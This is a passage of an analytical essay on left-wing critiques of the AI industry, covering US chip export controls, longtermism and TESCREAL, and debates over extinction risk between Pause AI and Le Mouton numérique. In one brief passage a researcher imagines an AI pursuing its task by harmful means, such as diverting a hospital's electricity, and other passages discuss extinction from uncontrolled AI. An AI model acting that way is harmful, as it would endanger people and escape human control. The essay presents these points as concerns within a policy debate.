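Morozov's argument holds up better against this than the critics' does, because he never assumed that China was weak. In 2018 he said that the Chinese model worked "without doubt", and described how the state had kept foreign companies out and given each large Chinese company a sector to develop. The spread of Chinese models even supports his argument a little. American companies said that regulation would let China catch up. They have so far avoided binding federal rules, and China has caught up a good deal anyway. Avoiding such rules was not enough to keep China far behind, though the gap might have closed faster under regulation.

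Open-weight models also give hospitals and cities some of the independence from American suppliers that Morozov wants for them, since nobody can raise the price of a model that a hospital already runs on its own machines. But hospitals and cities still depend on a Chinese company to release the next model.

An AI model that works well in an office application may be of little use on a battlefield, so none of this shows which country leads in military AI. Researchers have studied articles by Chinese defence experts, most of whom see serious obstacles to using AI in their army and expect the United States to stay ahead.

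### Who pays for the chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep American hardware from training AI that China might one day use as a weapon. The controls are a good test of Morozov's reading because they cost American companies money, especially Nvidia, which designs most of these chips.

Companies have tried to soften the US export controls on chips. Allen (2025), of the Washington think tank CSIS, writes that Nvidia responded to the first controls by selling China slightly weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, judged these "nearly comparable" for training AI, and in October 2023 the government restricted many more chips. Paul Scharre, quoted by CNAS (2023), another think tank, said the aim was to cut China off without unduly constraining American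 business. The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) thought business already had too much influence. It criticized a "free trade mentality" among licensing officials and told them not to see themselves as "the voice of business".

The committee had some reason to worry over the next two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

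By then Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centres in other countries, which had bought the chips legally. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, estimates that such rentals could raise the computing power available to China by at least 60% in 2026. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to extend export controls to them, but the administration acted before the bill became law.

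Under its rule of November 19, 2026, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly what 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide together. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

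This is expensive for the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a short news summary. Nvidia probably did not want such a rule, but it anticipated the pressure. Earlier that month, it had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

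Other American companies may gain. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new licences in the five countries, which gives American data-centre operators an advantage over local ones. American AI labs benefit if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. But the labs have also had losses, since the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes.

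BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations, so the Commerce Department may have wanted to distance itself from the rule. The timing was probably affected by a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over reports about his personal conduct. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) links his resignation to growing worry about rented chips in Southeast Asia.

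Company interests therefore explain the retreats and exemptions better than they explain the controls. Morozov's defenders could answer that military neoliberalism was never about Nvidia, and that defence technology investors can profit from a confrontation that hurts a chipmaker. That may be right, but it needs evidence of who pushed for which rule. Almost any policy benefits some company, so the benefit alone is weak evidence that the company shaped the policy.

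Even if security is the main reason for the chip controls, it doesn't follow that Congress should leave American companies alone. The United States can limit what Chinese labs rent in Malaysia without giving up a privacy law at home. China regulates its AI companies heavily, and even makes their models comply with censorship, yet they have become serious competitors.

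## Transhumanism, longtermism and the fear of extinction

The left suspects AI companies of exploiting the fear of extinction as well as the fear of China. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics think such warnings stem from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. There seems to be no independent account of what Le Monde diplomatique has printed on either view, so the criticism below comes from the wider left and not necessarily from the paper.

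The critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, and that it helps the companies that build AI. They also say longtermist ethics would allow people alive today to suffer for the sake of people who may never exist. These charges need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

### How the future comes to outweigh the present

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism from three premises: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and we have a duty to benefit them. According to Kessler (2024) in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, MacAskill thinks most of us already accept the first premise, since we mark nuclear waste to warn later generations and spend money protecting a climate that mostly they will live in.

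The second premise leads to very large numbers. In 2021 MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, suggested that 10^45 people could live in the Milky Way. Longtermism depends on transhumanism for this estimate, because they assumed that humanity would settle other planets and that many of the inhabitants would be digital minds, which need less room than bodies and can survive in harsher places.

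Longtermists then multiply the number of future people by the chance of saving them. If survival would lead to 10^45 people, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion trillion would save 10^21 lives on average, more than a hundred billion times the present population. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", made a similar calculation in 2013. The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a civilisation that lived on comfortably but never left Earth could also count as a catastrophe.

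Many people distrust a calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain beats any certain good. But longtermists can make their case with much smaller numbers. MacAskill thinks a civilisation on Earth could last hundreds of millions of years. If ten billion people were born in each century for only a hundred million years, there would be 10^16 of them, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives. Longtermists can therefore leave digital minds and space travel out of the calculation, and absurdly small chances then no longer outweigh everything else.

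The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, once a longtermist, think more than the arithmetic connects longtermism with transhumanism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists are transhumanists who hope for endless growth, and singularitarians expect superhuman machines to transform the world. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists look for the most useful ways to do good. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one overlapping movement that uses the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Kessler agrees that nobody can understand longtermism without its transhumanist background.

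Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, grants that the concept is useful for showing the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley. The concept is less useful for predicting what anyone wants to do about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants the companies to stop building more powerful systems, while Altman runs one of those companies. We can't tell from their common intellectual ancestors which of them is right, or even whose side a given longtermist will take.

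French transhumanists complain of being lumped together in a similar way. Roux (2023) argues that French-speaking critics fixed on the radical early version of transhumanism just as the movement was becoming more moderate and more progressive, from the late 1990s on. Some of the movement's fiercest opponents confirm that it became more progressive. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme* protests that ecologists, vegans and left-wing sympathisers are multiplying among the transhumanists, and that France's largest ecological fair invited one of them, a Belgian Green politician, to speak in 2016. But critics on the left can reasonably worry more about what Jeff Bezos does with such ideas than about what Belgian Greens do with them, since Bezos owns a rocket company and has spoken of a trillion people living in space.

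### Would longtermists sacrifice the living?

Torres told the news agency AFP that longtermism rests on the kind of principles people once used to justify mass murder and genocide, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The worry is that if nearly all value lies in the future, almost any harm done now seems justified when it makes that future a little safer.

The best evidence for a milder version of the charge comes from a longtermist, the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In 2013 he wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them has larger effects on the future. This ranks living people by their usefulness to later ones, though only in deciding whom to save, not whom to harm. Beckstead later ran the Future Fund,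 which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up for longtermist causes before his arrest for fraud.

Climate change is a more important case because it involves much more money. MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord think climate change is unlikely to cause human extinction, and Kessler concludes that, on their view, money should go to threats such as hostile AI instead. The philosopher Crary (2023) objects that this treats the people climate change is already killing or displacing as "relatively morally insignificant".

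MacAskill has answers to both charges. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that calculations justifying a harmful act by its good results are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when it would bring the best results. He also supports clean energy, which helps people now as well as later. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 argument is mainly about how to spend charitable money, and any way of spending it leaves some people without help.

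These answers deal with the accusation about genocide better than with the one about neglect. A rule against harming people doesn't stop a donor from moving money away from malaria or flood defences. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has given $480 million to causes it calls longtermist. Nobody knows where the money would have gone otherwise, but it was not available for people who are poor today.

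Kessler doesn't want to argue about the numbers. He thinks the damage is done once the future is given so much weight that the past and present hardly count, and he draws on Walter Benjamin, the German critic who died in 1940 while fleeing the Nazis. Benjamin distrusted the idea of history as steady progress. He wrote that workers draw their strength to fight from the memory of enslaved ancestors and lose it when told to save future generations. Kessler adopts his method of bringing fragments of the past into the present to disrupt the story powerful people tell about where history is going.

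This shows something longtermists leave out of their calculations. A country that grew rich from a colony may owe the colony's people something because of what happened, whether or not paying them improves the distant future. But Kessler's approach doesn't refute any of MacAskill's premises, and the left would find it awkward to give up the first, since part of the case for cutting emissions depends on it.

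It also has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A 3% chance that AI kills everyone alive would mean about 240 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Someone who rejects longtermism completely would still have reason to find out whether the chance is that high.

### What the warnings do to public attention

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Crary (2026) describes longtermism as the main ideological instrument the industry uses to get people to play down AI's harms and its environmental damage. On the radical left, Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, treats talk of doom as a way to avoid facing a catastrophe that began long ago. His examples include Lavender, an Israeli military system that picks out people as targets.

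Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it, or how serious the effects would be.

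People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity for present harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Those ratings should have fallen if attention to one danger crowds out another. In every group of the third study, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

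In the second study, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. It did not recur in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

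The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people indifferent to bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a person can be very worried about both dangers, but a parliament that spends time on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

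Government action so far offers mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. As *Big bang, low bar* recalls, the question of extinction reached the White House and Downing Street in 2023, and in November Britain held an AI Safety Summit. The House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by use and counts uses such as facial recognition as high-risk. Talk of extinction did not keep present harms out of the law, but the Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before such talk became prominent.

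Maxime Fournes, a former AI researcher, thinks regulators spend too much time on present harms. He leads Pause AI, an international campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023. In a long interview in Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a left-wing Belgian quarterly, he says that analysing a problem takes about six months and regulating it another year or two, by which time the models have changed. He put the longest tasks AI could then do alone at two hours, up from 30 minutes a year before. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he was right about the direction. His argument is a reason to write rules that anticipate better models, but not to neglect people whom a bad system is harming now, and he says himself that the two concerns don't compete.

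### Who gains from the fear

Gebru (2022) argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that effective altruists have set off a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Similarly, Eurozine's *Dangerous dreams* says OpenAI and Anthropic have "conveniently" concluded that the way to make AI safe is to develop it themselves. French critics of transhumanism have made a similar criticism of that movement, which CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* calls fear marketing combined with an economy of promises.

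Altman's career fits the accusation. In 2015 he called machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by the end of that year he had helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's early funding fits it too. According to Kessler, much of it came from Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also gave to longtermist causes.

Fournes replies that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other independent researchers developed the warning, not the companies. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic have largely stopped repeating it in public because it was bad for their image. He adds that many safety researchers could earn millions in the commercial laboratories but work for modest pay at non-profits. He is right about where the idea came from, but the researchers are less independent than he suggests, because Tallinn was also a major donor to Bostrom's institute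 at Oxford, which Fournes lists among the field's important institutions.

The warning has also caused trouble for a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the Financial Times reported that the directors behind the decision thought he was doing too little about longtermist concerns. He was back within days, so the company's commercial interests prevailed, but the directors would probably not have tried to remove him if the warning had been invented to serve the company.

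It is better to judge a warning by what its author wants done. "This is dangerous, so let us build it carefully" helps the company that says it. Fournes wants an international halt to the development of general AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, and this would stop the leading companies from selling what they most want to sell. He also proposes that developers should need permission for any training run above a certain size. It is less clear that this would hurt the largest companies, since they can afford the paperwork and the rule might protect them from smaller rivals.

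Hugues Bersini, the Brussels researcher who recommends simpler algorithms, says in the same issue that the big technology companies exploit scientists' alarm for their own ends, but that the scientists are right to be alarmed. He fears that a machine could pursue its task by harmful means nobody thought of, such as diverting a hospital's electricity.

Fournes overstates how far experts agree. He calls the conclusions of safety research unanimous and says that researchers in the field put the chance of extinction from AI at about 30% on average. But people who think the danger is imaginary rarely go into the field. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes one who thought the current approach would not lead to general AI and another who worried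 more about "evil corporations" than evil machines. Fournes also argues that even a 3% chance would justify an unprecedented effort, and that argument holds despite the disagreement. These numbers are guesses, but a critic who wants to dismiss them needs a reason to think the real chance is far lower, and the companies' motives are not evidence of that.

### Pause AI and Le Mouton numérique

Gresea, the research group behind the Belgian quarterly, declined to take sides between its interviewees. It also spoke to Le Mouton numérique ("the digital sheep"), a French collective that describes itself as anticapitalist, feminist and antiracist, and that wants societies to depend less on digital technology.

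Fournes says he is in favour of technology. His pause would leave existing systems running and redirect research to specialised tools, for example in medicine. Development of general AI could resume only after researchers had shown how to make it reliably pursue the goals people give it, and after societies had settled who would control it and how to share the wealth. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough, and that China has a reason to sign because it is behind.

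The interviewer asked Fournes why he doesn't campaign for public ownership, open models and workers' control instead. He accepts more democratic control over how AI is used, but he opposes releasing the most capable models openly and compares it to publishing the plans of a nuclear bomb. His position conflicts with the hope that open models will free hospitals and cities from their suppliers. Openly releasing a model that can find security flaws in other people's software may make a hospital more independent but everyone else less safe.

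Le Mouton numérique never addresses the risk of extinction directly. It refuses to be "against AI" as such, because a spam filter and a large language model have little in common, and because workers in poorer countries who label data are fighting for better wages, not for the industry's abolition. The collective attributes the harm to capitalism and the forms of domination that come with it, which AI reinforces.

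The collective's best example is its own campaign against the algorithm that France's family benefits office uses to choose which claimants to investigate. An investigation can freeze a family's income for a long time, and the collective believes the investigations' real purpose is to frighten people out of claiming. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a program, a civil servant or chance selects the families. The activists now fear that if they win in court and the office drops the algorithm, the press will lose interest while the investigations continue.

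This is a serious objection to treating every injustice that involves software as an AI problem. Fournes would make such scoring systems public and open to audit, which would help a family that the program had picked by mistake but not one that lost its income during a check carried out as intended. However, the collective's reasoning depends on the fact that human officials did the same thing before and could do it again. It doesn't apply to the case Fournes fears most, in which people have handed over so many decisions that no official is left to take them back.
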